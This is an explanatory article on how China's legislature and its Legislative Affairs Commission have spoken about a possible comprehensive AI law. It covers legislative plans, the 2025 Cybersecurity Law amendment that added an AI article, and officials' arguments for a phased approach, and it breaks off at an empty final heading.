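# What China's legislature has said about when it will write an AI law: statements of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission

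## Who speaks for China's legislature, and how a law reaches its agenda

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through ministry rules and clauses in laws on other subjects. As of November 2026, it had no comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute that sets general rules for the technology. Much of what the legislature has said about whether and when it will pass one came from the Legislative Affairs Commission, the staff office that drafts and reviews bills. But the legislature's leaders and, above them, the leadership of the Communist Party decide the timing, not the commission. How much weight a remark about an AI law deserves therefore depends on who made it and who had to approve it first.

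By the end of 2023, China had three sets of AI rules in force, each covering one kind of service. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user sees in a feed or an online shop, took effect in March 2022 and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis" (generated or altered text, images, audio and video) followed in January 2023 and require labels on content that could mislead the public. Interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They set duties on training data and require a security assessment for services able to sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued all three jointly with other ministries. In Chinese debates about AI law, "incremental" refers to this pattern, in which ministries write a narrow set of rules for each new technology as it arrives.

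### The legislature and its staff office

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, has almost 3,000 delegates and meets once a year, typically in March, for around ten days. Between those meetings, the NPC Standing Committee, with about 170 members, passes the vast majority of national laws. It meets for three to five days near the end of every second month. A smaller group within it, the Council of Chairpersons, effectively sets the agenda of each session and decides when a bill goes to a vote. These descriptions come from the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, an independent website that tracks the legislature and translates its documents. Its founder and editor, Changhao Wei, was a fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center at the time of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (2022).

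The Legislative Affairs Commission works for the Standing Committee. It has more than 200 staff, nearly all of them unelected civil servants, according to *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, 2018), a profile that NPC Observer updated in July 2025. The staff work full time, while Standing Committee members mostly serve part time. Chinese scholars class the commission as a "working body" that serves the legislature and has no lawmaking power of its own. It cannot submit bills directly, so the bills it drafts are submitted in the name of the Council of Chairpersons.

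The commission still has considerable influence over a bill. Every project has a lead drafter, most often a ministry, one of the NPC's special committees or the commission itself, and the commission may join another body's drafting early. Once the finished bill arrives, the Council of Chairpersons decides when to schedule it, and the Standing Committee reviews it, by default, at three separate sessions. Between sessions the commission gathers and summarises comments from ministries, local legislatures, experts and the public. It then recommends changes to the Constitution and Law Committee, the only body that may put a revised text before the legislature. As of July 2025 that committee had no staff and nineteen members, eleven of them full time by NPC Observer's count. It relies on the commission for most of the daily work, and some scholars complain that the commission can filter out views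 its leaders dislike.

NPC Observer looked at 51 bills that went through the default three-review process in the previous five-year term and found that they took an average of about ten months from first review to passage, and typically six to fourteen. Narrow amendments and emergency measures can pass after a single review. A comprehensive AI law would be neither, so it would probably take most of a year to pass after a draft reached the Standing Committee.

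### Legislative plans

Statements by Chinese lawmakers and their staff about future laws can reasonably be ranked by the approvals each one needs, though no official ranking exists. The Standing Committee's own legislative plans rank first by this measure.

The commission drafts the five-year legislative plan. It collects proposals from Party and state bodies, provincial legislatures, delegates, scholars and the public. Anyone proposing a law must argue that it is necessary and feasible, and institutions must also describe its main contents and give a drafting schedule. If those involved disagree about an important project, the commission's guidelines call for another round of assessment. The commission then sorts the remaining projects by how urgent and how ready they are. A former deputy director of the commission told Fan's interviewers that this work involves balancing competing interests,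 and that powerful groups such as the banks have influence. The Party leadership must approve the plan before the Council of Chairpersons gives final approval.

The current plan came out on 7 September 2023 and runs to 2028. NPC Observer, which translated it in full, sets out three categories:

- Category I has 79 projects for which conditions are relatively ripe, and which the drafters mean to submit during the term.
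- Category II has 51 projects that need prompt work and go to the Standing Committee once conditions ripen.
- Category III names about a dozen broad subjects, among them data ownership and basic labour standards, where more research must show which laws are necessary and feasible at all.

AI has no numbered project in any of them, and appears instead in a general paragraph at the end of Category I.

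NPC Observer's translation page describes the five-year plans as guidelines with no binding force. In a later analysis, NPC Observer placed them between binding authority and recommendation, closer to binding authority. Both descriptions can be true if the first is about law and the second about practice. Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, has said that the legislature may adjust the plan to actual needs, and that unlisted projects may also move forward when they are needed in practice and conditions are ripe. Even so, listed projects have had a large advantage. Over the two previous terms, the Standing Committee reviewed an average of about 75 per cent of Category I projects and 25 per cent of Category II projects. The present term looks similar. Huang Wei, a deputy director of the commission, said in 2026 that 58 of the 79 Category I projects were complete, according to the Chinese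 news site Huanqiu.

Annual plans turn the five-year list into a schedule. They need a lower level of Party approval, from the Standing Committee's own Party Group, and are drawn up in two steps. On 18 December 2023, the Council of Chairpersons approved in principle the NPC Standing Committee's work plan for 2024, *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), and it revised the plan on 16 April 2024. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) went through the same two steps in December 2025 and April 2026. The gap leaves time for the March session, because the Legislation Law has required planners since 2015 to consider what delegates propose there.

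An annual plan sorts projects into tiers, and a law's tier matters more than its inclusion in the plan. Bills already under review come first, and NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) shows them assigned to particular sessions. New bills due for a first review that year come next, and in 2023 they had no specific timetable. China Daily (2023) counted 17 bills already under review and 18 new ones. Backup projects (预备审议项目) are third. The Standing Committee may take them up if they are ready, but it does not commit to a date. Subjects for research come last.

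### Why a State Council plan does not settle the matter

The State Council, China's cabinet, also publishes an annual legislative plan, and its 2023 plan included submitting a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. That did not set a date for the legislature to consider the law, because the State Council is one of several bodies that can sponsor bills, and a sponsor's plan records only what the sponsor intends to finish. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) lists other sponsors, including the Central Military Commission, the Supreme People's Court and the NPC's special committees. Once a bill is submitted, the Council of Chairpersons decides when the Standing Committee will consider it. For the full NPC, the rules of procedure (National People's Congress, 2021) leave that decision to the Presidium, the steering body of each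 annual session.

These rules suggest that a cabinet plan cannot bind the legislature, but politics makes this less clear-cut. The same Party leadership oversees both institutions, and practically every bill that reaches the Standing Committee eventually passes. An entry in the State Council's plan is therefore decent evidence that ministries intend to draft something, but poor evidence of when the legislature will act.

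### The annual work report

Each March the Standing Committee's chairman reports to the full NPC on the past year and the tasks ahead. This report formally outranks any plan because the delegates vote on it, though the NPC has never voted down a report. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2024), which Zhao Leji delivered on 8 March 2024, appears with the 11 March resolution in which the NPC approved the report and its tasks for the coming year. The report names future laws in running prose, without the drafting bodies and priority tiers that a plan gives. It is a good guide to what the leadership wants to stress that year, but the plan is a better guide to timing.

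### The spokespersons

The commission held its first press conference on 21 August 2019. It named two spokespersons, Zang Tiewei and Yue Zhongming, who headed its research and legislative planning offices. Cao (2019), in *Legislative Affairs Commission spokespersons appointed*, quotes Zang as saying the purpose was to help people understand how the country makes its laws. The Party's Central Propaganda Department had approved the new system. The heads of those two offices have shared the role since, so the spokespersons change when the offices get new heads.

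Zang still held the post in December 2022, when he outlined the coming year's bills in China Daily's *Top legislature releases work plan for 2023* (2022). By 19 October 2023, Yang Heqing was presenting the new five-year plan to the press, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Wang Xiang is the spokesperson in China Daily's *New laws to strengthen legal system* (2024), from December 2024, and in Huanqiu's report on the October 2025 briefing, which covered an AI clause for the Cybersecurity Law. Huang Haihua briefed reporters in April 2025, according to Feng's dispatch for the Xinhua news agency, *编纂生态环境法典、制定民营经济促进法*, and in December 2025, according to China Daily's *Deputies now more engaged in legislation* (2025).

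The annual NPC session has a separate spokesperson. Lou Qinjian took that post for the March 2024 session, as China Daily's *New NPC spokesman meets with media* reported.

The commission usually holds its briefings a few days before a Standing Committee session and follows a fixed format. The spokesperson previews selected bills, reports how many people commented on recent drafts and what they broadly wanted, and then takes questions. According to Fan's profile, most of the questions appear to be arranged in advance, and no overseas outlet has asked one since October 2019. An answer about AI is therefore likely to be close to a short prepared statement from the office that drafts the legislative plans. That makes it a useful signal, even though the spokesperson has no power to schedule anything.

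The first press conference suggests that a law's place in the legislative plans is a better guide to its prospects than the tone of these answers, though two cases prove little. Zang said there that a personal information protection law, already on the legislative agenda, was taking time to draft. The Standing Committee passed it two years later, in August 2021. When a Legal Daily reporter asked about progress on a real estate tax law, Zang ignored the question, according to NPC Observer's *At First Press Conference, NPCSC Legislative Commission Reports on Public Comments* (2019). The 2023 five-year plan did not include that law.

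### Speeches, committee replies and scholars' drafts

Commission officials also speak at conferences and write articles, where they often give more detail and better explain their reasons than at press conferences. These remarks don't need the approvals that a legislative plan needs. The speaker's rank helps a little in judging how much weight to give them. As of July 2025, the director and two of the four deputy directors also sat on the Standing Committee, so they voted on laws as well as preparing them.

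A special committee's reply to a delegate bill is more formal than a speech, but the committee does not draw up the plan, so the reply and the speech are roughly equal as evidence of timing. Any delegation, or any 30 delegates together, may submit a bill at the annual session. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) describes what happens next. The session's secretariat advises against adding any of these bills to the agenda, in near-identical words each year, and the Presidium refers them to the special committees. Only about half of the bills contain a draft text. The committees consult ministries, Party bodies and the sponsors over four to six months, then report to the Standing Committee in October or December.

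Committees' replies to proposals fall into five broad types. A committee may note that a law passed that year already took up the proposal, or promise to consider it in a bill under review. It may pass the proposal to the drafters of a project already in a plan, or recommend that a plan include the subject in due course. Finally, it may conclude that a law is premature or unnecessary.

A 2023 bill for an AI law from Fang Lan and other delegates received a reply of the fourth type. Changhao Wei (2024) reports in *January 2024* that the Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee said State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. The committee promised to urge them to speed up drafting so that an AI law might enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

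That phrase can mean a very long wait. An NPC committee acknowledged in 2002 that China needed new legislation on household registration, but the law did not become a formal project until the 2023 five-year plan. By contrast, a 2021 delegate bill on protecting black soil led a committee to draft and submit a law within the year. Delegate bills do influence the plans. Huang Haihua said in December 2025 that 19 legislative items, whether passed, under review or scheduled, related to 43 delegate motions. But the NPC has not acted directly on a delegate's legislative bill in four decades.

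Scholars' drafts have no official status. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023, and academics from several institutions released another draft in March 2024. Both are easy to mistake for government texts because they have numbered articles, as legislation does, but no body with the right to sponsor a bill had submitted either one.

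## What the commission's spokespersons said at press conferences, 2023–2025

Searches of news coverage found only one press conference from 2023 to 2025 at which a commission spokesperson discussed AI legislation. On 23 October 2025, Wang Xiang announced that a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law would include one new article on AI. In the reports of that briefing, he does not mention a comprehensive AI law or a date for one.

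### 2023 and 2024

Searches under the names of Zang Tiewei, Yang Heqing and Huang Haihua found no remark on AI from either year. They could easily have missed a short answer in a briefing about other bills, so reading every briefing on the NPC's website or in the newspaper Legal Daily might still uncover one.

If the spokespersons did say nothing about an AI law, it was probably because their briefings preview bills and nobody had submitted one on AI. We could infer little from their silence about whether the commission wanted such a law.

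### March 2025: Lou Qinjian at the annual session

Lou Qinjian talked about AI in March 2025, speaking for the annual NPC session, not for the commission. Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, reports him saying that the government attached great importance to developing AI and preventing its risks. Lou also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, as a way to narrow the technological divide and stop innovation from benefiting only rich countries and wealthy people. He said China was ready to work with all countries on the healthy development of AI.

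Lou's remarks are about technology policy and diplomacy, not a Chinese statute or its timing. Immediately after them, the same article describes the Standing Committee's annual work report, in which the committee promised more research on AI legislation, so it is easy to attribute that promise to Lou by mistake. The article's calls for faster lawmaking also came from other people, including Ma Yide, an NPC delegate and law professor who wanted a dedicated plan for digital legislation.

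### 23 October 2025: Wang Xiang announces an AI article

Wang briefed reporters the day before the Standing Committee opened its eighteenth session. One of the bills he previewed was an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which has set China's basic rules for network security since June 2017. CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025) lists four changes to the draft since its first review:

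- fuller guiding principles for cybersecurity work
- new content on AI safety and development
- a closer fit with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law
- improved penalties.

None of the reports gives a question from a journalist, so Wang may have raised AI himself while introducing the bill.

Wang gave two reasons for this article of the law, one about growth and one about security. The fullest English account of them is China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). He said that AI was driving a new technological revolution and that building it into the economy would "inject new momentum into advancing Chinese-style modernization". On security, he said that new technologies had brought new challenges and that cybercrime was frequent. According to An's report for the financial news service Yicai, *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep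 Pace With AI Boom*, he also said these crimes were taking new forms.

In the Chinese that CCTV News quotes, Wang called the new article a 原则性规定, a "provision of principle". Such a provision sets a direction for policy and leaves detailed rules to other documents. He said it would cover five kinds of work:

- supporting basic research in AI theory and the development of key technologies such as algorithms
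- building AI infrastructure
- improving ethics norms for AI
- strengthening the monitoring and assessment of safety risks
- strengthening supervision of AI safety and finding new ways to carry it out.

The overall aim was the "healthy development" of AI, a stock phrase in Chinese policy that covers both growth and control.

English reports differ over whether Wang was talking about safety or security. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) uses "safety", while China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) says he promised stronger regulation of "AI security risks". The Chinese word, 安全 (*anquan*), means both. He probably mainly meant network security, since he was discussing the Cybersecurity Law and also spoke about cybercrime. Nothing in the reports suggests he was addressing the risk of losing control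 of advanced AI systems.

### The "small incision" method

Wang also said the amendment took a "small incision" (小切口) approach to the law's liability rules. In Chinese lawmaking, the term means changing only the part of a law needed to solve a specific problem. China Policy's *rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, an outline of Wang's answer, translates it as a "piecemeal approach".

The final amendment fits that description. It made fourteen changes to the 2016 law, which had 79 articles, and ten of those changes deal with penalties and liability. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the amending decision in full.

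Its main device is a scale of fines that rises with the harm done. A network operator that neglects its security duties may face a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem or endangers cybersecurity, the range becomes 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The amendment adds two higher levels:

- **Severe consequences**, such as a large-scale data leak, bring fines of 500,000 to 2 million yuan.
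- **Particularly severe consequences**, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, bring fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million at the top). The managers and staff directly responsible can face fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan each.

A similar scale applies to operators that fail to stop the spread of banned information. Another new article confirms that the leniency rules in China's general law on administrative penalties apply here too.

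According to CCTV News, Wang used the phrase "small incision" for these liability rules. He mentioned AI alongside them, as a further need that the amendment would meet. It is reasonable to see the AI article as another small change to an existing law, since it also lets legislators act without first agreeing on a whole new statute. But Wang did not say that China would regulate AI in general by small incisions, so the phrase is weak evidence of a wider plan.

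### From first review to entry into force

The amendment originally dealt with penalties and consistency with newer laws, and AI was added much later. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Party's central cyberspace office, which shares its staff with the Cyberspace Administration of China, first asked for public comments in September 2022 and did so again in March and April 2025. That office and the commission were the principal drafters, and the project was in Category I of the five-year legislative plan.

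The Standing Committee first reviewed the bill at its session of 8 to 12 September 2025, when the draft did not yet have an article on AI. The commission then sent the draft to provincial legislatures, central departments, research institutions and some NPC delegates, and the legislature published it for comment. According to a Constitution and Law Committee report translated by Geopolitechs, some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public asked for the law to respond to AI by supporting innovation and infrastructure as well as guarding against risks.

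The committee went through the bill article by article on 28 September, met again on 15 October, and then recommended the new article. It had probably settled the wording by the second meeting, eight days before Wang's briefing. If so, Wang was announcing a recommendation the committee had already agreed on, which makes his statement much firmer evidence than a spokesperson's comment about a law that nobody has submitted.

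Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law to better promote, regulate sound* (2025) reports that the bill went to its second reading on 24 October. The Standing Committee passed it on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took seven weeks and two reviews instead of the usual three. There was no separate public comment period on the AI wording, because the only one during the Standing Committee's review came before the bill's AI article existed.

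The original Cybersecurity Law took far longer than the 2025 amendment. NPC Observer lists it as a backup project in the annual plans for 2012 and 2014, and it went through three reviews between June 2015 and November 2016. A comprehensive AI law would resemble that project more than the amendment, since it too would be a new statute. The speed with which legislators added one article on AI is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they could pass a whole law.

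Legislators changed the AI article slightly during the October session. Under the draft Wang described, the state would "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". The final text keeps the supervision but moves innovation to a second paragraph, which supports new cybersecurity management methods and the use of AI to improve protection. Legislators also added the "application" of AI to the list of things to promote. English quotations of the article can differ because some use the draft. Geopolitechs quotes the draft wording in its introduction and the adopted wording in its translation of the decision.

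### What Article 20 requires

The new provision is Article 20. *October 2025* (Changhao, 2025) calls it China's first statutory provision on AI governance. In Geopolitechs' translation, the state "shall support fundamental research in artificial intelligence" and "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". The state must also promote infrastructure, including training data and computing power.

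This article assigns tasks only to "the state". It gives companies no new duties and names no ministry, deadline or budget. It also does not specify which AI systems need monitoring, what counts as a risk, or who writes the ethics norms. None of the penalty provisions in the amending decision refers to Article 20, so the new fines do not enforce it. A company that provides an AI service may still face those fines as a network operator if it breaks other articles.

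The word "shall" makes the text sound stricter than it is. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) quotes the Chinese, which uses the plain verb 支持 ("supports"). Chinese statutes normally mark a duty with 应当 ("shall" or "should"), which does not appear in the paragraph Zou quotes. The article is best read as a statement of policy with the rank of law.

Zou, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues that Article 20 puts into statute the experience of governing AI that had been scattered across ministry rules, including the principle of giving development and security equal weight. His description of the principle is fair, but Article 20 repeats none of the duties, which remain in the ministry rules.

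Article 20 may have practical value as support for later rules. Chinese ministries need a basis in a law or a State Council measure before they can add to people's duties, and Article 20, though very general, gives them a law to cite.

Zou's examples show other institutions supplying the detail. Ministry measures specify how providers must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in hidden data. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that makes fault the usual test for liability. Under that opinion, creating and using a recognisable digital likeness of someone without consent violates that person's rights. A generative AI provider can be liable if its system's output harms someone's reputation or privacy and it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. Courts can use these rules to decide a lawsuit, which they could hardly do with Article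 20 alone.

### What Wang did not say

China Policy's outline is the closest thing to a transcript of Wang's remarks. It follows his explanation of the amendment point by point, from the Party's leadership of cybersecurity work to the penalties. It also records him citing Xi Jinping's instructions to keep firm control of AI and steer it in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. Neither the outline nor the news reports of the briefing mention a comprehensive AI law. An official transcript could still contain a remark about one that everyone left out, but reporters would have had good reason to include it.

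On 28 October, an unnamed commission official told reporters in a written reply that the AI provisions "actively responded to" practical needs, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). This was the commission's view, but it did not come from a press conference, and the article does not attribute it to Wang.

Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports a remark by Wang alongside two statements that go further. The Party's recommendations for the next five-year economic plan, which the Party published the day the amendment passed, called for China to "refine relevant laws, regulations, policies" on AI. Hao Ping, a Standing Committee member, wanted a legislative framework to make AI technologies meet security standards. The recommendations carry far more political authority than a spokesperson's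 briefing, while Hao was giving one legislator's opinion. Neither statement specified a comprehensive law.

The best-known remark about waiting came from a forum in Beijing, not a commission press conference. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* reports that a senior official speaking there saw "no immediate urgency" for a comprehensive law.

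Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as part of a strategic shift away from a single AI law, which it said had stalled. This interpretation was reasonable at the time, because the State Council's 2025 plan had dropped its earlier promise to submit a draft, but nothing Wang said directly supports it.

The history of the Cybersecurity Law also counts against it. The 2016 version already had an article on protecting users' information, and the legislature still passed a separate Personal Information Protection Law five years later. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the legislative plans of both the State Council and the Standing Committee included work on AI legislation, described as "comprehensive" in the State Council's plan.

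## Why commission officials argued for a phased approach

Wang Hongyu of the commission's research office made its fullest case for waiting in a speech at the China Internet Rule of Law Conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024. Wang said China should take an inclusive, cautious and phased approach to an AI law. Geopolitechs (2024), whose author recorded the speech, describes it as the clearest explanation so far of the commission's thinking.

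Accounts differ on Wang's rank. Geopolitechs and MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) call him the director of the research office, but MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024), published the day after the speech, calls him a division chief. The lower rank is more likely, because the head of that office normally serves as a commission spokesperson and Wang does not appear among the spokespersons. Geopolitechs argues that Wang was in effect speaking for the commission, because it has to approve such speeches. Approval suggests that his superiors had no objection, but it doesn't mean that a division chief could commit the legislature to a timetable.

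### Safety and competitiveness

Wang accepted that AI raises problems of intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics. But he thought people should not exaggerate them, because an excessive pursuit of safety could stall the technology and make China lose its competitive advantage. He used the slogan 不发展就是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity".

Others in China made the same argument. Yang (2025), in *智能向善的新解法*, quotes Fan Mingzhi, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, who said the greatest risk was failing to develop, because stronger countries would have AI weapons. Companies pointed to American restrictions on advanced chips and said existing laws were enough. MLex judged that lawmakers were receptive to the companies, and noted that regulators had already softened or removed many duties in the draft rules on generative AI.

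Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 as an example of how law can hold back an industry. The Act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament lifted most of the restrictions in 1896, ten years after Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany.

The example supports only part of Wang's case. Parliament wrote the Act for steam engines, and the rules were still in force when a very different vehicle arrived, which shows the danger of fixing strict rules early. But the Act was a short law aimed at one pressing problem, much like the legislation Wang went on to recommend, and such laws can do as much damage as general ones if they are badly designed.

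A comprehensive law could also help companies by making their duties predictable. Yao Xu, secretary-general of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, opposes a comprehensive law. But he argues in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that clear limits and entry requirements reduce uncertainty and so can promote innovation. Wang's worry about competitiveness is therefore a better argument for a light law than for no law.

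### The European and American comparisons

Wang spent much of the speech comparing the approaches to AI regulation of China, the European Union and the United States, and what each meant for industry. The EU's AI Act, published in the bloc's official journal the next day, sets heavier duties for riskier uses of AI. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Wang said China should not blindly follow other countries, and should legislate according to its own conditions and its strategy for competition between major powers.

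In May 2026, Yao called the EU Act a cautionary example, saying that putting its high-risk rules into practice had raised many problems and that later changes would be extremely difficult. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an EU amendment had postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives some support to his caution, since it suggests that the EU had set dates it could not sensibly keep. But it also shows that legislators can amend a comprehensive law fairly quickly, which weakens his claim about the difficulty of later changes.

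Supporters of an early statute looked at Europe for a different reason. They wanted China to influence other countries' rules. Wang shared that aim, and said the design of China's AI law should lead international rulemaking "with Chinese characteristics". But China has no AI law for other governments to copy, and its ministry rules are a poor substitute because many of them concern politically forbidden content. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径*, wanted AI legislation with a global outlook that would give China a stronger voice in governance. Chinese scholars have also published a model law in several languages. The description of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025) presents it as an intervention in global AI governance.

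Yao doubts that legislating first is still so valuable. Many countries borrowed from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, because almost nobody else had mature rules. By the time their own versions took effect, he says, the EU had begun to reconsider the original. He expects countries to copy AI laws more selectively. That is plausible, but countries can only copy laws that exist, so waiting does reduce China's influence somewhat.

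### From interpretation to a general law

Wang proposed three ways to deal with AI before, or alongside, a general statute:

1. **Interpret existing law.** Legislators or courts would apply current rules flexibly to prominent disputes, such as whether developers may train large models on copyrighted works.
2. **Authorise rules for particular uses.** Local governments or the State Council would legislate for one application at a time, as they had for internet-connected and self-driving cars.
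3. **Pass "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵) laws, or amend existing ones.** These would address urgent problems that were holding back the industry.

"Small, fast and nimble" describes a short law or amendment that deals with one pressing problem. One example is the 2021 law against food waste, which has 32 articles and passed about four months after its first review. Another is the AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law by amendment in 2025.

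Wang separately discussed how the general AI law should fit with other legislation. He wanted it to cover only common and basic questions, because different uses of AI need different risk categories, qualifications and liability rules. It would have to be consistent with the three existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. He also wanted legislators to consider changing the criminal law to deal with serious abuse of AI.

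The published accounts of the speech don't include a test for moving from one stage to the next. The stages also don't have to happen strictly in order, since a court can interpret an old law while a city writes a new rule.

### Driverless cars as an example

Driverless cars show how the phased approach can work, because China has already tried several parts of it with them. Existing law covers some cases. If a car has a defect, an injured person can claim against its manufacturer under product liability rules, and if someone is behind the wheel, a court can treat that person as the driver. The law is harder to apply when nobody is driving, because traffic law is written for licensed human drivers.

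Local and ministry rules came next. Shenzhen's regulation on autonomous cars took effect in August 2022. Under the regulation, if a fully autonomous car with no driver is responsible for an accident, the owner or manager pays first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. In November 2023, four ministries launched a national pilot to let approved models onto public roads.

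Such trials can teach national legislators what a law needs to cover, but only if the lessons reach Beijing. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as scouting the route for national safety rules. When Baidu's driverless taxis spread in Wuhan, local taxi operators opposed them and people began to debate job losses. MLex reports that the city government downplayed the dispute and that the central government said nothing about it. A local government that wants investment has a reason to report success and leave out the problems, which makes local trials less informative than they look.

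The third method would be to amend the Road Traffic Safety Law. The legislature put a revision on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, and Yicai reported on 28 August that a draft was open for public comment. A revision could set one national rule on who counts as the driver. That would be more useful to a carmaker than separate city rules, but it would come at least four years after Shenzhen's rule.

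A general AI law on Wang's model would leave out nearly all of this, including the rules on licensing cars and where they could drive. It might instead set out how to divide responsibility among the company that develops an AI system, the company that offers it as a service and the person who uses it, because that question also comes up with medical software and chatbots.

### Do the existing rules leave gaps?

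Critics of the phased approach say it leaves companies with scattered rules of low legal rank. The law firm Han Kun's survey, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), covers these rules, from those on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to those on human-like chatbots in 2026. Duties overlap; for example, the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis both require certain providers to file their algorithms with the authorities. Han Kun nevertheless considers the system basically complete.

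Ministries have limited power to enforce these rules because the rules have low legal rank. In 2021, the State Council generally capped the fines that a ministry rule can create at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan for certain harms to health or financial security. Fines of this size are trivial for a large technology company. Regulators can impose larger fines only where a higher law, such as the Cybersecurity Law, also covers the conduct.

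Xu and Zhang made a broader criticism in 2024. They found five faults in China's AI legislation:

- unclear aims
- an incomplete structure
- uncertainty over which bodies regulate
- rigid methods
- gaps in jurisdiction.

They recommended a general law with specific rules under it. MLex also noted that the internet, industry, technology, security and science regulators often pursue different agendas.

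Scholars wrote drafts to show what a statute could do about these problems. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group's model law, translated as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of high-risk AI that would need a permit. Other systems would only have to register. A second group's draft, translated as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), set extra duties for "critical AI". It also set out the liability of developers, providers and users, and would have let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases.

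The critics' best evidence comes from copyright. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and only another law or a State Council regulation can add to the list. Courts can interpret the existing categories broadly, but they can't easily create a general exception for training AI. Cao reported that in March 2025 the deputy head of the China Writers Association called it urgent to work out copyright standards for AI. A year later, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that the Supreme People's Court was planning judicial policies on the legality of training data. By then, 20 months after Wang suggested trying interpretation first, companies and authors still had no clear national rule.

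Liability is a weaker example for the critics because the court answered some of the main questions without a new statute, including when a provider must pay for harmful output, in its September 2026 opinion on AI disputes. This is roughly what Wang had in mind. But the opinion can't create new regulatory duties, and it helps people mainly after they have been harmed.

An AI law might not settle data rights. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' law institute, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that rules on who owns data, how to trade it and how to share the income were the scarcest, and that their scarcity held industry back most. But the five-year legislative plan puts data ownership in Category III, for subjects that need more research. Legislators who can't yet agree on data ownership in general would probably find it no easier to agree on it in an AI law.

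Zhi supports the phased approach but also wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment raised to a higher legal rank when the time is right. A State Council regulation or a short law could do that. The low rank of the current rules is therefore a strong reason to upgrade some of them, but not by itself a reason to pass a comprehensive law.

### How much agreement was there?

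Wang also wanted to build more consensus before legislating, according to MLex. A Chinese journal published a symposium on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible, *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024). According to the editor's note, faster legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute. Supporters of a prompt law could cite the wide support for a statute, while those who preferred to wait could argue that drafters had no agreed design to start from.

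Zhou Guangquan, then a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua University's law school, took a similar line to Wang's in 2025. He told a forum in Beijing that the legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law. MLex reported this on 1 April 2025, paraphrasing his point about urgency. Zhou did not work for the commission, so his remark isn't a commission statement, though people could easily take it for one because the two bodies work closely together. It deserves more weight than Wang's speech as a guide to lawmakers' views, since Zhou's committee controls revised bills.

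Zhou was also reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, though other Chinese institutions were more open to it. MLex had reported in November 2024 that the internet regulator endorsed a safety framework that sorted AI into tiers and categories, and Yao later said the EU's risk tiers were worth trying.

In a Legal Daily article on 24 December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, pressed for faster action and called for legislation on the healthy development of AI. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) describes him as a senior government adviser and says the article revived the debate. Just over six months later, Legal Daily, an official newspaper, also published Zhi's defence of the step-by-step approach. This suggests that experts could still argue publicly about the timing.

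### What changed in Wang's remarks in 2026

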